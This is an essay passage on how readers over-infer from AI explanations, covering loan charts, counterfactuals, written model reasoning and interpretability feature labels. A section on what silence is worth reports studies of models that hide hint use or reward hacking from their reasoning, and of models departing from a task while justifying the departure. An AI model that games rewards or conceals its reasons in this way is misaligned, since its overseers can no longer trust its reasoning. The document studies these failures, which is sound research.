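| Counterfactual | Whether an input had helped or hurt | 4 |
| Counterfactual | How the score would move if an input increased further | 1 |
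| ICE curves | Which inputs mattered most | 9 |
| ICE curves | Whether an input had helped or hurt | 6 |
| ICE curves | How the score would respond for other applicants | 9 |

The researchers then put all three explanations on one dashboard, so that it contained the answer to every question. This did not reliably correct the mistakes. One participant had ranked the inputs from the ICE curves and, when the feature-importance chart seemed to match, took that as proof that the curves showed importance. Another could not understand the feature-importance chart and kept using the curves for everything. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never explained why the explanation people had started with could not answer their question.

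Supplying the missing information did not help, as it should have if people were merely filling a gap. This suggests that many of them had a settled but mistaken idea of what the explanation showed.

The interviews are open to a Gricean objection. An interviewer who hands someone a chart and asks which three inputs had the biggest impact seems to imply that the chart contains the answer. Participants may have been cooperating with the interviewer more than interpreting the explanation.

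A later survey in *Explanation Navigator* largely meets this objection. Its instructions told people that they would be judging whether a chart gave enough information, and every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six questions out of ten. The 54 people who saw only a feature-importance chart and a short note about it recognised 28.7% of these out-of-scope questions, and the 54 who saw ICE curves recognised 16.4%. Other groups, which tested remedies, did better.

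### Features that an explanation names

Seven of the nine interviewees thought that the inputs in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. This can be wrong. Suppose an applicant scores 47 and needs 50. An old bankruptcy lowered her score by 15 points, and her income lowered it by 2. She can't undo the bankruptcy, but earning £1,500 more would add 3 points, so the counterfactual mentions only her income. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that such explanations could hide a decision that depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic, and could persuade people that the outcome had been under their control.

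The maxim of Relation partly explains why a reader mistakenly infers that income mattered most. An explanation should mention things that bear on the outcome, so she can conclude that income mattered, which is correct here. To conclude that it mattered *most*, she must also rely on the maxim of Quantity and assume that a cooperative explainer would have named anything that mattered more.

The decision surfaces provide a sharper test, because Xuan and colleagues picked the two inputs for each plot at random from those the model used. The logistic regression used all seven inputs, which make 21 possible pairs, so a random pair has a 1 in 21 chance of being the two most important. The note in the decision-tree version called the plotted inputs "the two selected factors" without mentioning how they were selected. A reader who assumed they were chosen for a reason would naturally think they were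 the most influential.

About three-quarters of participants failed to see that they couldn't infer from the explanation that the two inputs it named were the most influential. Grice's maxims would predict that people make this inference, but the figure overstates how many did because it includes participants who marked the statement false.

Grice's maxims explain much less about how people read the ICE curves. All nine interviewees ranked the inputs by the shape of their curves, and one reasoned that the on-time payment rate mattered most because its curve was the steepest. They were comparing curves they could see, so they weren't inferring anything from the choice of which inputs to show.

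They may simply have had a different idea of importance. In a model that adds up straight-line effects, each input's contribution to the gap between the applicant's score and the average is

contribution = slope × (applicant's value − average value)

An ICE curve shows how an applicant's score would change as one feature changes. Suppose the score rises by 2 points for every extra £1,000 of income, but the applicant earns exactly the average. Her income then contributes nothing to the gap between her score and the average score, however steep the curve. If each late payment lowers the score by 1 point and she has six more than average, late payments contribute −6 points. "Impact" can mean either a feature's contribution to the score or the effect of changing it, so someone who ranks income first is wrong about why she got this score but has a sensible answer about what could change it.

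### Reasons taken as advice

The loan applicant took her chart as advice on what to change, as Relation would predict.

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) tested how well different explanations help people act. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a 26-month loan of €1,500. One group of 100 got no explanation, and another got a feature-importance chart based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors behind it. A third got two counterfactuals, one for the size of the loan and one for its length. The fourth saw the points system of a simpler, fully disclosed model.

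Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had the means to change their request to get the loan. They then answered two questions about which changes would improve their chances.

| Explanation | Felt able to act (1–7) | Correct answers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 |
| Feature importance | 4.46 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 |
| Full points system | 4.84 | 1.36 |

The feature-importance chart made people feel more able to act but did not significantly improve their answers. John-Mathews suggests that they wrongly thought they had enough information to change the outcome. One would expect this if people read reasons as advice.

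Still, the evidence is modest. The chart raised the rating by only half a point. In one of the two test questions, applicants had to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,000 to improve their chances, so anyone who relied on common sense would have got it wrong. Both the chart group and the group with no explanation scored below the 0.67 that random guessing would give.

In the *Explanation Navigator* interviews, too, only three of the nine people used the feature-importance chart to decide what Alex should change. People read reasons as advice much less often than they read named inputs as the most important ones. To show that the maxim of Relation is responsible, a study would have to give people the same explanation for different purposes, and no study here did.

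### Features that an explanation leaves out

The loan applicant's most serious mistake was to think that only the two features in her chart affected the decision. In theory, this completeness inference is the best match for Grice's maxim of Quantity, but these studies provide surprisingly little direct evidence that users make it.

John-Mathews comes closest to testing what users infer from omitted features. He also asked participants what would happen to their application if they had life insurance, or if the bank had approved more of their past requests, neither of which the counterfactuals mentioned. Although the counterfactuals were true, people who had seen them predicted the model less accurately than people who had seen no explanation, averaging 0.56 correct answers out of two compared with 0.78.

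Participants may have concluded that the unmentioned inputs didn't matter. However, they couldn't give that answer, because the only options were a better chance, a worse chance and "I don't know". The lower score could also mean that more people chose "I don't know", which the test counted as wrong even though it was the right response for someone who had seen only the counterfactuals. John-Mathews himself suspects that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else.

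There is better evidence for a weaker inference. People seem to rank the features an explanation omits below those it names. Anyone who agrees that BMI and glucose were the most influential of seven inputs has also concluded that the other five mattered less. Seven of the nine interviewees made a similar judgment about the counterfactual. One of them also used an omission as evidence on the dashboard, arguing that Alex's number of loans must have helped him partly because the counterfactual didn't include increasing it. None of these studies examined whether people go further and dismiss omitted features altogether.

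The law can give an omission more meaning. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules for US lenders as they stood in 2019. A lender that turned someone down had to state its actual, specific reasons, in practice no more than four. A sample form offered phrases such as "length of employment" and "no credit file". The lender could not leave out any factor that was a "principal reason" for the refusal.

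An applicant who knew about this last requirement could reasonably infer that anything missing from the letter was not a principal reason, though it could still have affected the decision. She couldn't tell exactly what "principal" meant, because neither the statutes nor the regulation defined it well. The official guidance suggested two methods, which can give different results. Suppose a lender awards points for each input, and an applicant gets 10 for income and 12 for payment history.

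| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 12 |
| Average for all applicants | 20 | 18 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 15 | 20 |

A loan applicant's largest shortfall is in income (10 points) when the lender compares her with all applicants, but in payment history (8 points) when it compares her with those who only just passed. If the lender's letter has room for only one of the two, its choice of comparison determines which one she hears about.

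A list of four reasons would have helped the applicant with the two-bar chart, because it could have named all four of the six inputs that lowered her score. It would have left out the two that raised it, and Barocas and colleagues show why those matter too. Suppose the model adds up the contributions of the inputs, and one of those two is length of employment, which added 3 points. She finds a better-paid job, so her income now adds 9 points instead of subtracting 10. That change alone would lift her score from 31 to 50, just enough for the loan. But because she has only just started the job, length of employment now subtracts 4 points instead of adding 3. Her score is 43, and the lender refuses her again.

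The applicant took the letter's silence to mean that she could safely change anything it didn't mention. The maxim of Quantity explains this well, because a cooperative adviser would have warned her if changing jobs could ruin her chances. But the letter listed only reasons for refusing her, so it would have left out her job if that had counted in her favour.

### Signs and directions

The same US rules let lenders name a factor without saying what was wrong with it. According to the official interpretation that Barocas and colleagues quote, a lender could write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

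When a refusal letter gives "length of employment" as a reason, most readers will assume that theirs was too short. They may be wrong, because a model's output need not always rise or always fall as an input increases. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more. Someone refused by that model for staying too long might respond to the letter by staying in the same job.

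Quantity can explain this reading, because a lender that meant something as surprising as "too long" would have said so. But a reader who believes that lenders like stability will reach the same conclusion without considering the lender's wording, just as Bob could work out that it had been sunny in Rome. The same doubt applies to participants in Xuan and colleagues' study who thought that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. A study could separate the two explanations by giving the inputs unfamiliar names. Background knowledge would then be no help, so only people reasoning from the wording would still infer a direction.

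Four of the nine interviewees made a different mistake about direction. They thought the sign of a bar on the feature-importance chart showed which way to change the input. One argued that three inputs had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them.

The formula for contributions shows the error. A contribution is negative if the slope is positive and the value is below average, or if the slope is negative and the value is above average. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income adds 2 points to an applicant's score, and she earns £5,000 less than average. Her income contributes −10. Suppose each percentage point of available credit she has used lowers her score by half a point, and she has used 20 points more than average. Her credit use also contributes −10. The two bars look identical, but to raise her score she would need to increase her income and reduce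 her credit use.

Four interviewees made the reverse mistake with the counterfactual. They inferred that any input that had to increase must have lowered Alex's score. But an applicant whose income raised her score because it was above average may still need to earn more to reach 50.

None of Grice's maxims leads naturally to these conclusions. The interviewees seem to have misunderstood what a bar or a suggested change literally means, which in his terms is a mistake about what is said rather than what is implicated.

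Cancellation can test whether people infer from the chart that a higher income would help or take the bar itself to mean that. Suppose a note beside the chart reads "Your income lowered your score, but raising it would not help." If people find the note informative, they had made the inference and the note cancelled it. If they find it contradictory, they took the claim to be part of the bar's meaning. None of these studies included this test.

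### From one case to a general rule

All nine interviewees assumed that Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants, because they thought the model treated everyone's inputs the same way. This was a reasonable guess, but nothing on the page supported it. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, the curves for different people are parallel, so one person's curve shows how anyone's score would respond. But Alex's model was a neural network, in which the effect of one input can depend on the others.

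Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people build a general picture of a model from local explanations. They ran a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107. Participants played private lenders looking at a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each of the applicant's details had raised or lowered that prediction. Participants could call up new sets of requests and invent their own to see what the model would predict.

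Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. The online group's average rating was 4.33 before they saw any explanation and 4.75 after they explored the shaded table. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and tried to predict its output in eight cases. They got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, they lowered their average rating to 3.64. The supervised group spent longer on the task and got an average of 2.85 right. Their average rating fell from 4.60 after exploring the table to 3.73 at the end.

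Six of the supervised participants thought aloud. One looked for rules "that always apply". Another soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, but a later case contradicted this. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another detail, such as gender, had also contributed. Some expected each input to push the prediction steadily in one direction, and called the model illogical when that didn't happen.

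These results show that people struggle to form an accurate general picture of a model from local explanations, and that they overestimate how well they have done so. Chromik and colleagues did not test a group that saw no explanations, so the results don't show that the explanations made anyone's predictions worse. They also told participants to learn how the model behaved in general, unlike the loan applicant, who decided unprompted that income mattered most for everyone.

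Grice's theory could still explain a small part of this. People who are given examples to learn from may expect them to be typical, since a cooperative teacher would choose typical ones. The 16 requests were not typical, because Chromik and colleagues included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, although the model was right on 83% of the cases held back for testing. But people also generalise from things that nobody chose to show them, such as a week of bad weather in a new town, so these participants could have generalised without assuming that anyone had picked typical examples.

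## How users read a model's written reasoning

Unlike a bar chart, a language model's written reasoning reads very much like a person explaining a decision. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and writes a short paragraph before deciding. It writes about the applicant: "First I looked at her income, which is well below average. She has also missed several payments. That is too much risk for a loan of this size, so I would refuse." The lender sends her this paragraph with the refusal.

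A chain of thought is text that a model writes on the way to its answer. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so what it writes about an applicant's income can affect its decision on the application. Processing inside the network that the model doesn't write down can affect the decision too. An after-the-fact self-explanation is text that a model writes when someone asks why it gave an answer. That text cannot have affected the answer, though it may still describe the reasons correctly.

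Both kinds of text show which considerations the model wrote down, but not whether those considerations settled the decision. To find out, someone would have to change the application and run the model again.

### Reasons in the first person

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. Listeners can rarely check a person's testimony about his own reasons. If a human loan officer tells the applicant that her missed payments worried him, she has no better source and will normally believe him. The model's paragraph has the same form, including the use of the first person. Grice's maxims should therefore apply better to written reasoning than to a chart, and relying on them could lead her to several conclusions that the text can't support.

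A loan officer who follows the maxims of Quality would not tell an applicant that he looked at her income first unless he had, and he would not call the loan too risky without evidence. So when a model gives her the same explanation, she concludes that it took these steps and had good grounds for each.

Suppose a model refuses a loan because a branch manager attached a note to the file recommending refusal, and would have approved it otherwise. The model's written explanation mentions the applicant's income and payments but not the note. A human loan officer following Grice's maxim of Quantity would have mentioned anything else that decided the matter, so the applicant makes the completeness inference that only her income and payments counted.

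Under the maxim of manner, speakers should be orderly. Someone who says that he took off his boots and got into bed implies that he did it in that order. The applicant may likewise assume that the sentences follow the order of the model's thinking, and that each step led to the next. The word "so" strengthens this assumption because, like "therefore", it commits the writer to a link between the risk and the refusal. But the risk can be a good reason to refuse her without having caused the refusal.

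A self-explanation answers a question that somebody asked, so a reader has grounds to infer something from a missing reason. A chain of thought is more like rough notes, and people leave a great deal out of notes to themselves. If readers reason as Grice describes, and if they assume a machine has cooperative intentions at all, they should conclude more from an omission in a self-explanation than from the same omission in a chain of thought. An experiment could easily test this, but none of the studies here did.

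### Which sentences led to which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote out their reasoning on 15 school maths problems. The researchers then deleted one sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. They defined influence as follows, where M(q, s) is the next sentence the model writes when it is given the problem q and the earlier sentences s:

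Sentence c influenced sentence t if M(q, all sentences before t) and M(q, all sentences before t except c) differ in meaning.

The model always chose its most probable continuation, so random variation could not produce a difference. Another language model rated how similar the original and rewritten sentences were, from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and dropped the cases in between.

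They then asked 80 people 50 questions. All the participants were native English speakers with a university degree. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin without the influential sentence. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with AI reasoning made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

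Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's. Guessing at random would have scored about 25%, so something in Qwen3's text probably drew them to the wrong sentences. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants picked the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 10 times.

In one example, the problem is to find how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's text continued with a question about what to find first. A reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint instead.

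Grice's maxims of Manner and Relation would predict the natural choice, because a reader who expects an orderly explanation looks for the sentence that supplies the fact and treats the "Hmm" as filler.

But this example also suggests that people understand more than their scores imply. The problem gives the length of a sprint and was still in the model's input, so no information was lost when the researchers deleted a sentence that repeated that length. By their definition that sentence had no influence, although the 60 metres mattered to the answer. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed its total for the week. Someone who thinks the model reached 540 metres by multiplying 60 by 9 may be right and still fail the test.

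The study provides good evidence that people can't trace how one sentence led to another, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand why a model gave its answer. It also had no group that was told the same text was a person's notes, so it can't show whether readers made the mistakes because they believed the writer was cooperative.

### What silence is worth

The applicant can infer something from the paragraph's omission of the manager's note only if the model would usually have mentioned such a note. In the Rational Speech Act model, this depends on *s*, here the chance that the model's reasoning leaves out a factor that affected its answer. If she starts with even odds that the note had an effect, and the model never mentions a factor that had no effect, the omission should again bring the probability that the note had no effect to 1/(1 + *s*).

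Researchers can estimate *s* by planting a factor themselves. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put hints about the answers in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, which makes *s* about 3/4.

Training can change *s*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

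| Source of the reasoning | Share of cases with no mention (s) | Probability of no effect, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's run, at the start | 11.2% | 90% |
| Google's run, at the end | 36.4% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints | about 75% | 57% |
| A model that never mentions the factor | 100% | 50% |

The last row is the only one where silence is no evidence, since the reader's odds start even and stay even. In Google's run, silence was still evidence at the end of training, but much weaker than at the start. A reader could not have told from one piece of reasoning which stage of training it came from.

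Counting mentions of hacking would have misled her more. Google reports that signs of shortcut-taking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This was a small run, and no production model came out of it.

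The applicant's argument assumes that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the note if it had mattered. That premise fails here because training can discourage a model from mentioning it. People can allow for similar pressures on one another when they know about them. If a company punishes staff who report accidents, a month without reports is poor evidence of safety, but people have to know about the punishment to see this.

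Planted hints are an artificial test, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues consider too narrow in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). They had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts at one prompt, Gemma-3-27B predicted that a line of code would return values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

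Gemma did not write out its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues also applied the method to models that do, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning. The maxim of Quantity is little help with causes like the misleading names. Someone who asks for reasons expects considerations that support the answer, and the name of an input doesn't support anything, so even a fully cooperative explainer might leave it out.

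Reasoning that mentions a departure from the task can still mislead the reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks in which models should have stayed faithful to a source. When GPT-4o failed to do so, its reasoning usually discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. Claude Sonnet justified departing from the task in 65.1% of its reasoning, for instance by arguing that the source was misinformation. A reader who hasn't seen the original instruction will see only what looks like responsible judgment.

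### Predicting the next answer

Written reasoning can leave out a lot and still be useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether it helps people predict what a model will do. They showed 28 students a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the altered version. The students guessed without an explanation in the first phase and with one in the second. Some explanations were chains of thought, and others were written after the answer.

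The students' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be luck. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Practice may account for some of this, since the explanations came in the second phase.

Two language models gained far more than the students on a similar task, but they could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth scored as a wrong answer. With explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations helped about equally. In one condition, the weaker model went from guessing on 57% of the questions to 91%, while the share of its guesses that were right rose only from 84% to 88%, so most of its gain came from answering more often. The students had to answer every time,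 so their two-point gain is a fairer measure of what an explanation adds.

The students also wrote down how they made each guess. Some did well by finding a criterion in the explanation and applying it to the new question. One noticed that the explanation held only "if all conditions align", saw that the new question changed a condition, and was rightly unsure. Another argued that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one. Grice's maxim of relation may explain this, since a reader who expects every detail to be relevant will try to use it.

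Hong and Roth use Grice's maxims only to write the altered questions. To test Quantity, for example, they would change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" They don't use the maxims to explain what readers inferred, so their results neither support nor undermine a Gricean account of over-reading. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which are far behind the models of late 2026.

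*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests in which models, rather than people, made the predictions. For every model evaluated, the self-explanations helped another model predict the first model's answers in related cases. An explanation can help with prediction and still omit what decided a particular case. The applicant's paragraph leaves out the manager's note, but it may help someone predict that the model will refuse other people with low incomes and missed payments.

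### Long explanations and confident ones

An explanation's length and tone can also make people more confident in an answer than they should be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated this likelihood. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

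The maxim of Quality explains the effect of wording better than the maxim of Manner does. Under Quality, a speaker shouldn't sound sure without good evidence, so a listener can take a confident tone as a sign that the evidence is good. That inference is reliable as long as the tone matches the strength of the evidence, which would explain why matching them helped.

Language models often make claims with a force that doesn't match their evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) argues from the maxims of Quantity and Quality that the force of a claim should be in proportion to the speaker's evidence. It compares 75 essays by language models with 150 by human experts and non-experts. The models' essays had more rhetorical flourish relative to their signs of real evidence, and about twice the density of phrases that sound hesitant without tying the doubt to any evidence. If readers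 take such phrases as honest doubt, cautious wording could mislead them too. But the prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain some of the hedging, and Bakhshi analysed only the texts, not how readers responded to them.

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that people's ratings of how logical a text was depended mainly on their existing views of AI's ability to reason, and that writing style did not affect their judgment of that ability.

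The effect of length is harder to derive from the maxims. Under the maxim of Manner, speakers should be brief, so someone who gets three paragraphs where one would do may look for a reason, and might decide that the answer has a lot of support. But when Grice's reviewer uses extra words to describe Miss X's song, readers conclude that she sang it badly. In the Tetlock experiment, extra details made people's predictions less extreme, whereas in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, extra text made participants more confident. If the maxims can explain either effect, they don't predict which one will occur.

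Readers may simply treat length as a sign of effort or knowledge, without asking why anyone chose to write so much. An experimenter could distinguish this from reasoning based on Grice's maxim of Manner by telling some readers that the program writes 200 words whatever the question. Readers who had been reasoning from Manner should then stop being impressed by the length.

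## How feature labels and circuit diagrams say more than their evidence

Researchers and auditors also read explanations of AI systems, to find out what happens inside a model, and they know far more about the methods than applicants and patients do. But the explanation they read is often a phrase of three or four words, a diagram with a dozen boxes, or a paragraph of ordinary English. Each omits most of the evidence behind it, so the reader has to decide what the omissions mean, as the loan applicant did with her two bars.

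### How a feature gets its label

A neural network turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A neuron produces one of these numbers, and it fires on a word when its number rises above a threshold, often zero. Researchers also label features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time.

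The usual way of making a label, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes, has three steps.

1. Researchers collect passages that activate the feature.
2. A language model reads the passages and writes a short description of what activates the feature.
3. Another language model uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score.

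In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Each label's score was the correlation between the activations predicted from the label and the neuron's actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

### "Only rivers" and "every river"

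A researcher who sees a feature labeled "names of rivers" may conclude that it fires only on river names and that it fires on all of them, though neither is stated in the label. The first conclusion is about precision, the share of the feature's firings that are on river names. The second is about recall, the share of river names that make it fire. The researcher could check both by running 1,000 passages through the model.

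| | Names a river | Names no river | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Feature stays silent | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40/60, or 67%, and recall is 40/50, or 80%. If she predicts that the feature fires on exactly the passages that name a river, she will be wrong about 30 passages and right about the other 970, an accuracy of 97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that the feature never fires would be right 94% of the time.

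Grice's maxim of Quantity explains the "only" conclusion well. If the feature also fired on names of roads, a cooperative labeller would have written "names of rivers and roads". The "every" conclusion is harder to classify. Quantity applies here too, since a labeller who knew that the feature fired only on names of European rivers would have said so. But "names of rivers" is also a generalisation like "birds fly", which is true even though penguins don't. Someone who reads it as "all names of rivers" may be misunderstanding its literal meaning.

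Both conclusions depend on Mill's premise that the speaker knows the facts, and here the speaker usually doesn't. The model that wrote the label read only passages on which the feature fired, so it had no information about which river names don't activate the feature. If it read only the strongest cases, it had no information about the weak ones either. Researchers should therefore infer little from what the label leaves out. This may be hard to remember, because the label looks the same as one from a colleague who has spent a week studying the feature.

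### How accurate the labels are

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested both conclusions on 300 GPT-2 XL labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of labels. To test "every", they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To test "only", they searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire and asked a language model whether those passages fitted the label.

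On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their labels (recall), and the labels fitted 50% of the text that made the neurons fire (precision). Huang and colleagues swap these terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's behaviour. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

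These were the best labels by their own scores, and a higher score within the group didn't mean a more accurate label. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So although half of the label is wrong, the scoring test will miss the error more than 99% of the time. A researcher who sees a score near 1 beside the label may take it as evidence that the neuron fires on everything the label covers, which the test barely checks.

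The wording of a label can also be ambiguous. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron also fires on question marks. By Quantity, a labeller who meant only periods would have written just "periods", so the longer phrase implies that the neuron fires on other punctuation too. But "specifically" suggests that the labeller was narrowing the claim to periods. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear how distant the relation can be. As Huang and colleagues point out, people who disagreed about such a phrase would normally ask the speaker what it meant, but with these methods there is no speaker to ask.

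GPT-2 XL is an old model, and labelling has improved. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. They used AI agents to experiment on each neuron of a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before describing that neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the comparison was random text. Tigges and colleagues could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

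This is much better evidence than the older scores. If half the test passages made the neuron fire, 95% accuracy means the description covered at least 90% of those firings, which is good support for the claim that the neuron fires only on text that fits the description. The support for the claim that it fires on every such text is much weaker. If the description is "bodies of water" but the neuron ignores lakes, the judge would rarely make the mistake that exposes the error, because random passages seldom mention a lake. The test with newly written text doesn't establish the "every" claim either, since it shows only that some text fitting the description makes the neuron fire.

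### Cases that a feature skips

Training can leave gaps in a sparse autoencoder's features, so that a feature doesn't fire on some inputs that fit its label. Suppose one feature responds to words that start with S and another to the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. It can use one instead of two by building "starts with S" into the snake feature and not activating the general feature on "snake". Researchers call this feature absorption.

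*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates the effect in a toy model with known features, where a specific feature occurs only when a general one does. The autoencoder learned a version of the general feature that fired only when the specific one was absent. The paper proves that in such a hierarchy absorption lowers the error that training tries to reduce, so we shouldn't expect more training of the same kind to remove it. The paper also found similar gaps in real language models, in features that detect a word's first letter.

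The gaps needn't follow any pattern a person would recognise. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a "starts with S" feature fires on 95% of the words that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Sometimes the general feature still fires weakly on the absorbed words. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which a concept occurs ten times. Its main feature fires on seven and other features cover the remaining three, so recall is 70% and the absorption score is 30%.

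This could matter a great deal to an auditor. Suppose she searches a million conversations with a feature labelled "requests for help with explosives", but a separate feature has absorbed the requests about pipe bombs. Her search will miss them. Every result she checks may be correct, which will make her trust the label more, even though correct results are evidence only of the search's precision, not its recall.

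The maxims of Quantity and Manner conflict here. Under Quantity, a label should mention the exceptions, but under Manner it should be brief, and a list of arbitrary exceptions can't be. Even a labeller that had found the exceptions might leave them out. The more basic problem is that the labeller hadn't found them, because it had no reason to look at text where the feature was inactive. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by building artificial data from 16,384 known features, which lets researchers compute the precision and recall of each learned feature exactly. Researchers don't have a list of known features like this for a real language model.

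### Detecting something and using it

A feature can respond to rivers without affecting anything the model writes. But a researcher who reads that the feature detects rivers will probably also conclude that the model uses it to deal with rivers. She wants to know how the model works and, by the maxim of Relation, expects the label to be relevant to that.

Huang and colleagues tested this by changing neurons' values while the model ran. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, then replacing their values with those from a prompt about the year 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, picking neurons by their labels worked no better than picking them at random. Picking neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words worked much better. Some neurons therefore did carry the information, but the labels were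 a poor guide to which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

The newer descriptions also do better on this. Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones that a judge model simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

An accurate account of when a neuron fires may leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" to the model's output, both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which covers only when it activates, doesn't mention John. Someone who relied on this description would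 have little chance of guessing why the neuron mattered in either case.

### The strongest examples

Researchers often check a label against the passages that activated the feature most, which makes labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 passages, and a researcher looks at the 20 strongest and finds that all of them name rivers. If those 20 had been drawn at random, the researcher could be 95% confident that at least 86% of the feature's firings were on rivers, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. But the 20 strongest aren't a random sample, so they don't support that estimate, and the other 9,980 passages could be mostly about roads.

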